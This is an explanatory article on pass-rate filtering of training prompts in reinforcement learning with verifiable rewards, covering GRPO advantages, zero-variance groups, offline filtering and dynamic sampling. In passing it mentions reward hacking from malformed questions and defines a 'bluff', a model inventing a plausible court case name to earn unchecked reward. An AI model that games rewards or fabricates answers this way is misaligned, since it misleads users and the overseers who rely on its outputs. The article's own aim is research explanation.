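# Pass-rate filtering of prompts in reasoning reinforcement learning and its effects on model behavior

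## How pass rates decide what a model learns from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks that come with tests. It usually comes late in a model's development. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) places it after pretraining on huge amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network trained on people's preferences scores the model's responses. This order is not strict, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, produced sophisticated step-by-step reasoning in a pretrained model by applying the method to it directly.

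The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), in which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI replaced the preference-trained scorer with a verification function. The function gave correct responses a fixed reward, set to 10, and all others 0. Half of the roughly 30,000 training problems were in mathematics, and the other half were instructions with constraints that a program could test.

The most common training algorithms use differences between a model's attempts at the same checkable problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore often drop such problems and keep the ones the model solves some of the time. A problem's pass rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, so this selection is called pass-rate filtering.

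### One problem, eight attempts

A model might be trained on the question "How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" The reference answer is 400. Researchers call the question and its reference answer together a prompt. They call the model in training the policy, which they treat as a probability distribution over responses, and each response they sample from it a rollout.

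Suppose the model produces eight rollouts. Two of them start from 999, subtract the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5, add back the 99 multiples of 10 that this subtraction removes twice, and arrive at 400. Four others leave out the last step and arrive at 301. One removes only the multiples of 10 and arrives at 900. The last gives no answer before it reaches the token limit, the maximum length that the developers allow (a token is a word or a piece of one). A program compares each final answer with 400 and gives the two correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

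These rewards are "verifiable" only in the sense that a program computes the score. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, start from the observation that real checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

The next step turns rewards into a change in the model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate value model to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces responses that beat the prediction. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers dispensed with the value model. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

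advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the earlier work, a learned reward model scored the responses in groups of 64. Later work replaced the reward model with a checking program.

For the counting problem, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. These values use the version of the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less than the number of rollouts gives +1.62 and −0.54, but the difference matters little here.

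GRPO assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, then raises or lowers those tokens' probabilities accordingly. The four rollouts that were one step from the right answer get the same −0.58 as the one that reached the length limit. If one of the two rollouts that answered 400 had guessed luckily after muddled reasoning, the tokens in that reasoning would also have received +1.73.

The advantages don't depend on the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages in the example would still be +1.73 and −0.58. For a given group size, only the number of successes matters. A single success in eight gets +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, while a single failure in eight gets −2.65. With four successes in eight, each success gets +1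 and each failure gets −1. Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

A rare rollout gets a large advantage, but the absolute values of the advantages in its group add up to less than in an evenly split group. In a group of eight, they total about 5.3 with one success, 6.9 with two and 8 with four. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the upper limit on the reward-driven update grows with this total, so evenly split groups have the greatest potential to change the model. The actual update may be well below the limit.

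### When every attempt gets the same reward

Now suppose that all eight rollouts reach 400. The mean reward is 1, so every reward minus the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is also 0. If all eight answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and the other two values are again 0. In both cases the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Some implementations set the advantage to zero by rule, as in *SCOPE-RL* (2026). Others add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a one-line proof that this makes the advantage exactly zero for every rollout. Some variants of GRPO use the reward minus the mean without dividing, which also gives zero.

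*LEEPS* (2026) calls such a set of rollouts a zero-variance group. The developers have spent compute generating all eight responses, but the rewards produce no update. (A separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model, if developers use one, can still have an effect.) In PPO, by contrast, if the value model predicts a reward of 0.3 for a prompt, a failed rollout still falls below that prediction, even when every other rollout failed too.

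All-correct and all-wrong groups both have constant rewards, but *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes in passing that only the all-wrong group represents a failure to find a solution. The model has little left to learn from the counting problem once it solves it every time. It may have a lot to learn from a problem it always fails, but GRPO provides no training signal for that problem.

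How often this happens depends on the pass rate, p. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. A zero-variance group therefore has probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight:

| Pass rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Zero-variance group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.85 | almost 0 | 0.85 |
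| 0.1 | 0.43 | almost 0 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | almost 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Larger groups are less likely to have zero variance, but they require more sampling. At a pass rate of 0.1, the probability of zero variance falls from 0.43 with eight rollouts to about 0.19 with sixteen. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the pass rate below which more than half of all groups have zero variance. It is 0.159 for groups of four, 0.083 for eight, 0.042 for sixteen and 0.021 for thirty-two. Doubling the group size roughly halves this threshold, so a model needs very large groups to learn reliably from problems it almost never solves.

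One of their own runs went wrong in this way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, for different lengths of time and then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. The version with the most fine-tuning started with an average pass rate of 0.187, for which the formula gives zero variance in about 19 percent of groups. By step 200, its pass rate had dropped to 0.020, for which the formula gives 85 percent.

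The 85 percent figure was calculated from an average pass rate, not counted from the training groups. The average comes from 40 test problems, which were not the training problems, and averages can hide zero-variance groups. If a model always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half, every group has zero variance. Yet the average pass rate is 0.5, for which the table puts the share of zero-variance groups below one in a hundred. On a mixed set of problems, the real share is always at least as high as the share calculated from the average pass rate. So the general picture in Aphale and Liu's run is probably right, but the exact number is not very reliable.

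### What a pass rate belongs to

In offline filtering, developers measure each prompt's pass rate once, before training begins, and keep only the prompts within a chosen band, such as 0.1 to 0.9. Dynamic sampling, a component of *DAPO*, discards groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong at each training step and draws more prompts until the batch is full.

A problem's pass rate depends on the model and the token limit as well as the prompt, so it isn't a fixed measure of the problem's difficulty.

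A prompt's pass rate changes as the model trains. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO raises the probability of success on a prompt above that of the starting model. *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts its model solved on every attempt kept rising during training. The counting problem, with its two successes in eight, may therefore be useful for training now but useless a week later. Pass rates can also fall, as they did in Aphale and Liu's failed run.

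The token limit on responses also affects pass rates. *DeepSeekMath* capped responses at 1,024 tokens, while *DAPO* capped them at 20,480. A model that needs about 3,000 tokens to solve a problem will have a pass rate of zero under the smaller cap, but may have a higher one under the larger cap. Developers commonly score a response that hits the limit as a failure, and *DAPO* warns that this can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. A filter that uses only pass rates therefore cannot distinguish problems the model is unable to solve from problems it is unable to finish within the limit.

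The checker also belongs on the list. *Tulu 3* reports that a more flexible way of extracting the final answer sometimes raised models' scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. The models' answers were the same, but the checker recognised more of them.

Measured pass rates also vary by chance, because they are estimated from a limited number of tries. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1 has a 43 percent chance of yielding no successes in eight tries, so an "unsolvable" label based on eight tries will often be wrong.

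### From problems to habits

GRPO applies the advantage to every token of a rollout, so it reinforces how the model reached the answer as well as the answer itself. If the model tested its formula on a small case first in the successful rollouts on the counting problem, it becomes more likely to test small cases, and if it guessed, it becomes more likely to guess. The same parameters produce its responses to every other prompt, so the change may extend beyond counting problems. Only experiments can show whether a particular habit carries over, and five terms help distinguish the possibilities.

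A disposition is a tendency that appears across many problems, including ones unlike the training problems. For example, a model has a disposition to check its work if it learned to recheck its sums on competition mathematics and now also rereads a contract before summarising it. Rechecking only sums would be a narrower skill.

Persistence is continuing to work on a problem after early attempts fail. In the counting example, a model might get 301, try the same method on the numbers up to 20, find that it gives six when counting directly gives eight, and start again.

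A model gives up when it stops working on a problem that it still had a fair chance of solving with further work. For example, the same model detects the mismatch between six and eight but submits 301 anyway, with thousands of tokens left. Giving up is awkward to measure because it depends on what would have happened next, so a short response alone does not show it. An experimenter would have to make the model continue from where it stopped many times and count how often it reached 400.

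Abstention is declining to answer. A model that responds "I don't know" when asked for the birthday of a private person it has no information about is abstaining but not giving up, because further work would not have helped. Responding "I don't know" to the counting problem could well be both abstaining and giving up, and the checker would give it 0, the same score it gives 301.

A bluff is a wrong answer that a model gives because it is rewarded without being checked. For example, a model that has to cite a court decision makes up a plausible case name, and a rater gives it full marks without looking it up. The 301 in the example is an ordinary mistake, because the program checks it and gives it no reward.

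In GRPO, a group of attempts at a problem changes the model through its rewards only if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. Either a filter removes the other groups or their advantages are zero. The model therefore learns from rewards only on problems it sometimes solves. Users will also give it problems that no attempt solves, because they are too hard, lack a necessary fact, or have no answer. Which habits does this training reward, and what will the model do on problems it cannot solve?

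## Filtering prompts before training

Developers usually do the first round of filtering before training begins. For this offline filtering, they must choose which model attempts the prompts, how many attempts it makes, and what token limit and sampling settings it uses. They then decide what range of pass rates to keep and when to measure the pass rates again.

### The measuring model

The natural choice for measuring pass rates is the model about to be trained, because only its pass rates show how often its groups of answers will have zero reward variance in the first training steps. For *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI had a fine-tuned model answer every prompt ten times and took a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), He, Liu and colleagues also used their starting model, and dropped every prompt that it always or never solved.

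Some developers use a substitute for the trained model's own pass rate because its attempts are expensive to run. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), a strong general model answered each web-research question 32 times from memory, and the researchers kept the questions it got right less than 30 percent of the time. This measures how hard a question is without a search engine, so a question that takes a single search to answer would pass the filter, even though a model that can search might solve it every time.

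A substitute can also be too weak. Mistral, a French AI company, first filtered its mathematics problems by having Mistral Large 2, a general model, attempt each one 16 times. It then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems and had that model attempt the entire original collection, also 16 times per problem. According to *Magistral* (2025), filtering with Mistral Large 2 alone would probably have discarded many hard but solvable problems as unsolvable.

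Measuring pass rates with both a weak and a strong model gives more information than using one model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) dropped problems that the weak model always solved and those that the strong model always failed. In mathematics, it also dropped problems that the strong model solved at least 75 percent of the time if the weak model solved them at most 6 fewer times in 16 attempts. For example, it would drop a problem that the strong model solved 14 times in 16 and the weak model 9 times, because the problem left little room for improvement.

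A strong model's pass rate is a better indicator of whether a problem can be solved at all, but it can't replace the pass rate of the policy being trained. The policy may never solve a problem that the strong model solves half the time, and that problem would then give GRPO no training signal.

### The number of attempts

Suppose a prompt has a true pass rate of 0.05. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.95^8, or 66 percent. With 64 attempts it is 0.95^64, or about 4 percent. The table gives the chance of seeing no success at all:

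| True pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.001 | almost 0 |

A model with a true pass rate of 0.31 on a prompt will fail eight attempts in a row one time in twenty. The pass rate that gives the same chance of failing every attempt is 0.17 for 16 attempts, 0.046 for 64, and 0.023 for 128. A "never solved" label therefore means only that the pass rate is probably below the figure for the number of attempts made.

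The number of prompts wrongly labeled unsolvable depends on the collection. If a collection has 300 prompts that the model cannot solve and 200 with a pass rate of 0.05, about 133 of the 200 will have no successes after eight attempts each, so nearly a third of all the prompts with no successes will be solvable. After 64 attempts each, only seven or eight of the 200 will still have no successes.

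The effect of dropping a hard prompt depends on the group size used in training. In groups of eight, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 has zero reward variance about two-thirds of the time, so it would be useful in only about a third of groups. In groups of 128, which Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) uses, the same prompt would almost always produce at least one success. It therefore makes little sense to measure pass rates with eight attempts when training uses 128.

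More attempts take more compute. Sixteen attempts at each of the roughly 501,000 problems that Mistral had after its format checks come to about eight million responses. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* suggests stopping early to save compute. If the model only has to solve a prompt once for it to be kept, sampling can stop at the first success. This saves the most compute on easy prompts. A prompt that the model never solves still takes the full number of attempts, and those attempts are often the longest.

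Measured pass rates often form a U shape, with tall peaks at 0 and 1 and few prompts between them. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, found this pattern with 16 attempts per mathematics problem. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports it for software repair tasks, where a model either consistently solved or consistently failed most of the issues. (The researchers there were choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, but the measurement is the same.)

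Part of the U shape can come from sampling. *SWE-Master* used between 3 and 12 attempts per issue. If true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, three attempts would still put a quarter of the issues at exactly 0 and another quarter at exactly 1. The two ends together would hold about 15 percent of issues with 12 attempts and about 12 percent with 16. Bounhar and colleagues report a large mass at both ends after 16 attempts, which is harder to explain by sampling. If the U shape is real, whether most prompts are kept depends on how the filter treats the two ends, and moving an upper cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 changes little.

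### The token limit and the temperature

Pass rates should be measured with the sampling settings used in training, so that they match the rates the model will have there. Temperature controls how much the sampled responses vary. At a low temperature, a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so a prompt it would solve one time in five in training may have a measured pass rate of zero. Moonshot AI measured pass rates at what it calls a relatively high temperature. He et al. trained at a temperature of 1 because the model's responses soon lost their variety at 0.6, which would be a reason to measure pass rates at 1 as well.

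The token limit can matter even more. Bounhar and colleagues measured pass rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. They then retested it on 256 of the problems it had never solved, with a limit of 42,000. They write in the main text that a "significant fraction" became solvable, but in the appendix they report that most of the 256 still had low pass rates and a "small yet non-trivial mass" had moved to higher ones. They chart the result without giving a percentage, so longer responses made some of the problems solvable, but probably a minority.

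Even that minority may not all be due to the token limit. The second round gave the model new attempts as well as more tokens, and a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 44 percent chance of failing all 16 attempts. Retrying the same 256 problems at 16,000 tokens would have shown how many the model could solve just by trying again.

Other results from the same experiment make it plausible that the token limit strongly affects filtering. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with 30 problems, the untrained model scored 73 percent with a limit of 42,000 tokens, and its responses averaged about 21,000. At the start of training, with a limit of 16,000, it scored roughly 33 percent. A filter using the lower limit would have made some of these problems look harder than they did at the higher limit.

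### What the never-solved pile contains

Some of these problems went unsolved because of bad luck or short limits, and others are beyond the model. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) looked for the second kind by requiring 128 failures in 128 attempts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model. It kept 1,000 such problems from one collection and 1,382 from another, all for testing. For training, it allowed up to six successes in 128 attempts so that the model would still have something to learn from. According to the table above, a problem with 128 failures could still have a pass rate of 0.01.

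A wrong reference answer also produces a pass rate close to zero. If the answer key for the counting problem gave 401, the checker would reject every correct response. To find such errors, Mistral checked whether most of the model's 16 responses agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. If they did, the developers assumed that the reference was wrong and dropped the problem.

This rule can remove good problems when a mistake is common. Four of the eight responses to the counting problem gave the same wrong answer, 301. If a fifth had done so, making a majority, the rule would have discarded a sound problem with a correct reference answer, from which the model could have learned to avoid the mistake.

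Microsoft AI had four models of different strengths attempt each problem and sorted the problems into difficulty brackets by pass rate. When even the strongest model did poorly on a problem, a judge model compared the strongest model's most common answer with the reference answer, in random order and without knowing which was which. The developers dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer and otherwise kept it as genuinely hard. This check could keep the counting problem in the training set, unless the judge made the same mistake as the models.

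The pile also holds questions that have no answer as written, such as a geometry exercise whose diagram went missing when a program copied it from a textbook. *P1-VL* (2026), which covers physics olympiad problems with images, divides zero-pass problems into hard reasoning and malformed questions. Its researchers warn that training on malformed questions can lead to instability or to reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. They repaired part of the pile and put it back into training. The cross-domain researchers added questions that require a calculator or extreme numerical precision to the list of likely culprits. (Unanswerable questions can be useful in training if the reward recognises "I don't know" as the right response.)

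A pass rate of zero looks the same in all these cases, which is a reason to check the problems before measuring their pass rates. *Sage-Med* (2026), which describes a medical model, first established what counted as a supported answer and only then had the model make eight attempts. Its rules for sorting the results include a warning against automatically treating failure as evidence of a useful hard task. The opposite error can occur when a checker accepts some wrong answers and so gives a hopeless problem a pass rate above zero.

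### The cut-offs

In theory, the best pass rate for a single update is one half. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that at this rate a group of rollouts is most likely to pass the filter and contains the most pairs of one success and one failure. A group of eight with four successes has 16 such pairs, while a group of eight with one success has seven.

Many developers choose wide bands that lean towards hard prompts. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) kept every prompt that the model solved at least once but no more than 80 percent of the time, and lowered the upper limit to 40 percent for instruction-following prompts. *P1-VL* set the upper limit at 70 percent and lowered it further during training. Such bands make sense if the model is expected to improve. A prompt with a 90 percent pass rate may soon reach 100 percent and become useless, while one at 10 percent may stay in the useful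 range for most of the run.

Estimating pass rates from a few attempts also makes the filter's cutoffs imprecise. *Act Wisely* (2026) made eight attempts per prompt and kept any prompt with both successes and failures. This rule keeps a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.5 more than 99 percent of the time and one with a true pass rate of 0.05 about a third of the time.

*QUBRIC* (2026) compared training on prompts from three pass-rate bands. The main band, from 20 to 50 percent, contained about 8,000 prompts. The band from 10 to 30 percent gave the weakest results overall, but it contained only 3,500 prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder prompts from that of fewer prompts. Training without any filter lowered the score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, by 6.8 percentage points. The researchers concluded that having a filter mattered considerably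 more than its exact band. Their rewards came from a model that graded responses against lists of criteria, so the result may not apply to problems with a single checkable answer.

*HybridResearcher* (2026) compares a curated set of prompts with the full pool of 21,000 from which it was selected. With the same training recipe, the model scored 27.2 percent after training on the curated set and 21.0 percent after training on the full pool. Rewards differed within 71 percent of the groups in the curated set, against 38 percent in the full pool. Even in the curated set, the remaining 29 percent of groups taught the model nothing because their rewards were identical. The researchers say the selection also removed noisy data, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the pass-rate filter.

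Published recipes differ in almost every respect:

| Recipe | Measuring model | Attempts | What the developers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | A fine-tuned model | 10 | Everything except most of the trivial prompts |
| *Magistral*, second pass | A 24-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning | 16 | Neither the easiest nor the unsolved: 38,000 of 501,000 (8 percent) |
| Bounhar and colleagues | The model they were about to train | 16 | Everything below a pass rate of 1, including 0 |
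| *P1-VL* | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72 | Pass rates up to 0.7, with repairs to part of the zero-pass problems |
| *Sage-Med* | The answering model itself | 8 | About 0.3 million of 2.5 million (12 percent) after all checks |
| *Beyond Repeated Sampling* | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 128 | Pass rates below 0.05: about 11,800 of 103,000 (11 percent) |

The three percentages are close to one another mostly by coincidence. The figure for *Magistral* includes problems that Mistral removed because of suspect reference answers, and the one for *Sage-Med* also reflects checks unrelated to difficulty. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* counts only the hard problems in its collection, most of which other developers would have discarded.

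Pass rates also don't show whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or guessed it. Moonshot AI therefore had a model guess each answer without reasoning and removed the prompt if any of eight guesses was right. This test is strict, since a prompt whose answer the model can guess one time in twelve has about a 50% chance of being removed.

### When the labels go out of date

A pass rate measured before training describes the starting model. Suppose that model solves a prompt one time in a hundred. Sixteen attempts will probably all fail, and the developers will drop the prompt. If training on other problems later raises its pass rate to 0.2, a group of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures 83 percent of the time, but the prompt would no longer be in the training set.

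*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes this problem in models that learn to use external software. In two training runs with small models, only about 20 percent of prompts produced different rewards within a group. Which prompts do so can change as the model improves, so the researchers consider a single round of filtering before training unreliable.

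Labels at the easy end last longer. In the same runs, most prompts that the model solved on every attempt in one pass through the data were still fully solved in the next. Labels in the middle are less stable. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selected prompts by their past results and then checked them against the current model. Most of the prompts that failed the check were relatively easy. Their past results had made them look useful, but the model had since learned to solve them.

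A change in the token limit can make a label outdated even if the model stays the same. Microsoft AI began training with a limit of 8,000 tokens and repeatedly doubled it to reach 128,000. A "never solved" label from the first stage could be wrong as soon as the second began. He et al. also raised the limit in stages, and at the start of each stage they dropped the prompts that the model had fully solved in the previous one. This keeps the training set from becoming too easy, but it doesn't restore the prompts they removed at the outset because the starting model never solved them.

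Other developers bring such prompts back. As its model improved, Mistral added harder problems that it had filtered out earlier. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) started training a coding model on 1,200 problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. Every 100 training steps, it added 500 problems that the current model had failed 16 times in a row. The model could probably already solve some of these occasionally and had failed them only by bad luck. Others may have been broken or far too hard, in which case the model would have learned nothing from its attempts at them.

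*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) limits this waste by returning only a sample of the removed problems. After each pass through the data, the developers removed the problems that the model had always or never solved. They then gave each never-solved problem a 10 percent chance of returning, because the model might learn to solve it, and each always-solved problem a 1 percent chance, because the model might forget how. About 90 percent of the training samples still produced a useful signal. The labels came from the training attempts themselves, so keeping them current required no separate sampling.

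## Filtering prompts during training

A filter that runs during training uses rollouts that the current model has just produced, so it doesn't have to rely on old labels. Its drawback is that developers can't tell that a group of rollouts is useless until they have generated it.

### Dynamic sampling step by step

The standard method is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced in March 2025. One training step works like this:

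1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample G rollouts for each prompt (16 in the published run).
3. Score every rollout with the checking program.
4. Discard each group with 0 or G correct answers and put the others in a buffer.
5. If the buffer is not yet full, draw new prompts and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same model.
6. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

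The published run used 512 prompts per batch with 16 rollouts each, and the developers split the 8,192 rollouts in each full batch into 16 successive updates. A discarded prompt stays in the training set and may come up again later.

The refill in step 5 keeps the number of useful groups constant. Without it, a batch of 512 prompts would contain fewer useful groups as the model learned to solve more of the prompts on every attempt, and the updates would become noisier.

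### What the ablation shows

The researchers started from plain GRPO with Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, and added one change at a time. They tested each version on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per problem:

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the token limit | 36 |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38 |
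| + a penalty for very long responses | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling made the largest difference, at 8 points, but the ablation is cumulative, so this is the gain over a recipe that already had four other changes. Dynamic sampling might have added more or less to plain GRPO, and the other changes might have looked larger or smaller if they had come after it. The table also has only one score for each recipe, with no indication of how much scores vary between training runs.

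*DAPO* also compares training with and without dynamic sampling in a baseline setting. It describes the benefit there as reaching the same performance faster, which is different from the higher score in the table.

Two later papers found smaller gains from the full recipe. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, which averaged 60.3 percent on six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO and 61.8 percent after the full recipe. In *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 37.9 percent on five benchmarks after GRPO and 39.8 percent after the full recipe. These models were much smaller than Qwen2.5-32B and had already had more training, so the results don't contradict the original ones, but they suggest that developers shouldn't expect 8 points from dynamic sampling alone.

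### The cost of a full batch

Suppose that 60 percent of groups have zero variance. To fill a batch of 512 useful groups, the developers need about 512/0.4 = 1,280 prompts. At 16 rollouts each, they generate 20,480 rollouts, use 8,192 and throw away 12,288. If they draw new prompts only in batches of 512, they need three batches, or 24,576 rollouts, and end up with about 100 more useful groups than they need.

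Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in groups of eight and found that the share of rollouts in zero-variance groups rose from roughly 60 percent to over 80 percent. At 80 percent, filling a batch with 512 useful groups of 16 rollouts each takes 2,560 prompts and 40,960 rollouts. Dynamic sampling therefore needs more rollouts per batch as the model gets better at its training set.

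Xu and Ding also give a formula for the cost. If a prompt has a pass rate of p, the expected number of attempts until there is at least one success and one failure is:

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

If the first attempt succeeds, which happens with probability p, the model needs an average of 1/(1 − p) more attempts to produce a failure. If the first attempt fails, it needs an average of 1/p more to produce a success. Weighting these averages by the probability of each case and adding the first attempt gives the formula. The average total is 3 attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 100 at 0.01.

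The algorithm published in *DAPO* gives each prompt a fixed 16 rollouts, drops the prompt if they all get the same reward, and draws a new one. It therefore never samples one hard prompt 100 times in a single step. Xu and Ding's account of the compute required by dynamic sampling describes a different method, which keeps resampling the same prompt until the rewards differ. In *DAPO*, the compute required depends on the share of prompts in the whole training set whose rollouts all get the same reward, and dropping these prompts means the model trains less on hard ones.

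More rollouts don't necessarily take proportionally more time. In a system that waits for every response in a batch, the longest responses take up most of the generation time, and the shorter ones add little. *DAPO* makes this point and reports that dynamic sampling had no significant effect on total training time, because the model needed fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues ran every method for 1,000 steps, so fewer steps couldn't make up for the extra sampling. In their comparison, the full recipe took 905 GPU hours, 1.7 times as long as GRPO's 528. Xu and Ding warn that the "steps" in published results are usually updates, and that there may be five times as many rounds of sampling. A graph with updates on the horizontal axis therefore understates how much compute dynamic sampling uses.

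### The argument for intermediate pass rates

Dynamic sampling removes only the groups the model can't learn from. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should also remove prompts with pass rates close to 0 or 1.

Their argument starts from a common training objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for this objective has a known exact form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With rewards of 1 and 0, each correct response becomes e^(1/β) times more likely relative to the incorrect ones.

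The researchers then ask how far the starting model is from this best policy. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a prompt with pass rate p, it is:

distance = log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

If p is 0 or 1, the distance is zero, because all the responses have the same reward and the multiplication changes nothing. For other pass rates, the researchers derive a lower limit:

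distance ≥ p(1 − p)/(2β²)

The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), is 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5 and only 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. This difference is the basis for the conclusion that the model learns most from prompts with pass rates near 0.5.

The proof assumes a very strong penalty (1/β much smaller than 1), and even then the limit is only approximate. With a weaker penalty it can be badly wrong. If β is 0.1, the formula gives a lower limit of 12.5 at a pass rate of 0.5, but the exact distance is about 4.3. The exact distance is also no longer largest there. It is about 6.7 at a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.9 at a pass rate of 0.9, so the same reasoning would favour hard prompts. *DAPO* has no such penalty. A better reason to prefer a pass rate of 0.5 is that evenly split groups allow the largest single update, whatever the value of β.

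### Balanced and skewed bands

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO on batches of 16 prompts, with 16 rollouts each. They compared balanced bands, which are symmetrical around 0.5, with skewed bands, which cut off only the easy or the hard end. The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks:

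| Pass rates kept | Band | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| All | No filter | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | Balanced | 28.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | Balanced | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Balanced | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Balanced | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Balanced | 29.9 |
| Above 0 | Skewed | 24.9 |
| Above 0.4 | Skewed | 23.8 |
| Below 1 | Skewed | 24.2 |
| Below 0.6 | Skewed | 25.8 |

(The paper prints an average of 27.3 for the band above 0 and below 1, but its five scores average 28.1.)

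Filtering to this band is equivalent to dynamic sampling, and nothing else in the recipe changed, so the comparison isolates the effect of dynamic sampling better than the cumulative ablation does. Dynamic sampling added 1.8 points. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it added 0.3 points, from 39.6 to 39.9, while keeping prompts with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the score to 41.8.

The results for the skewed bands are harder to explain. Dropping only the all-wrong groups scored 1.4 points lower than no filter, and dropping only the all-correct groups scored 2.1 points lower. The first result is unexpected because dropping all-wrong groups replaces useless groups with others that may be useful, which should work at least as well as no filter.

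One possible explanation is that the researchers also rewarded correct formatting and staying in English. Rollouts that all have the right answer can still differ in these rewards, so the groups that the filter removed were still of some use for training. The result could also be due to chance, since AIME has only 30 problems and the model solved between none and four of them, depending on the band. Solving three more AIME problems raises the average over the five benchmarks by 2 points, which is more than the whole gain from dynamic sampling.

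The differences between neighbouring bands are therefore too small to show which is best. The overall pattern is more convincing, because all five balanced bands scored higher than no filter and all six skewed bands scored lower.

Narrow bands may also reduce accuracy on easy problems. Bae and colleagues break down results by difficulty level on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. On the easiest level, the model solved 38 of 43 problems (88.37 percent) without a filter and 36 (83.72 percent) with the band from 0.3 to 0.7. The gains on harder levels were larger than this two-problem loss, at eight of 105 problems on level 3 and ten of 128 on level 4.

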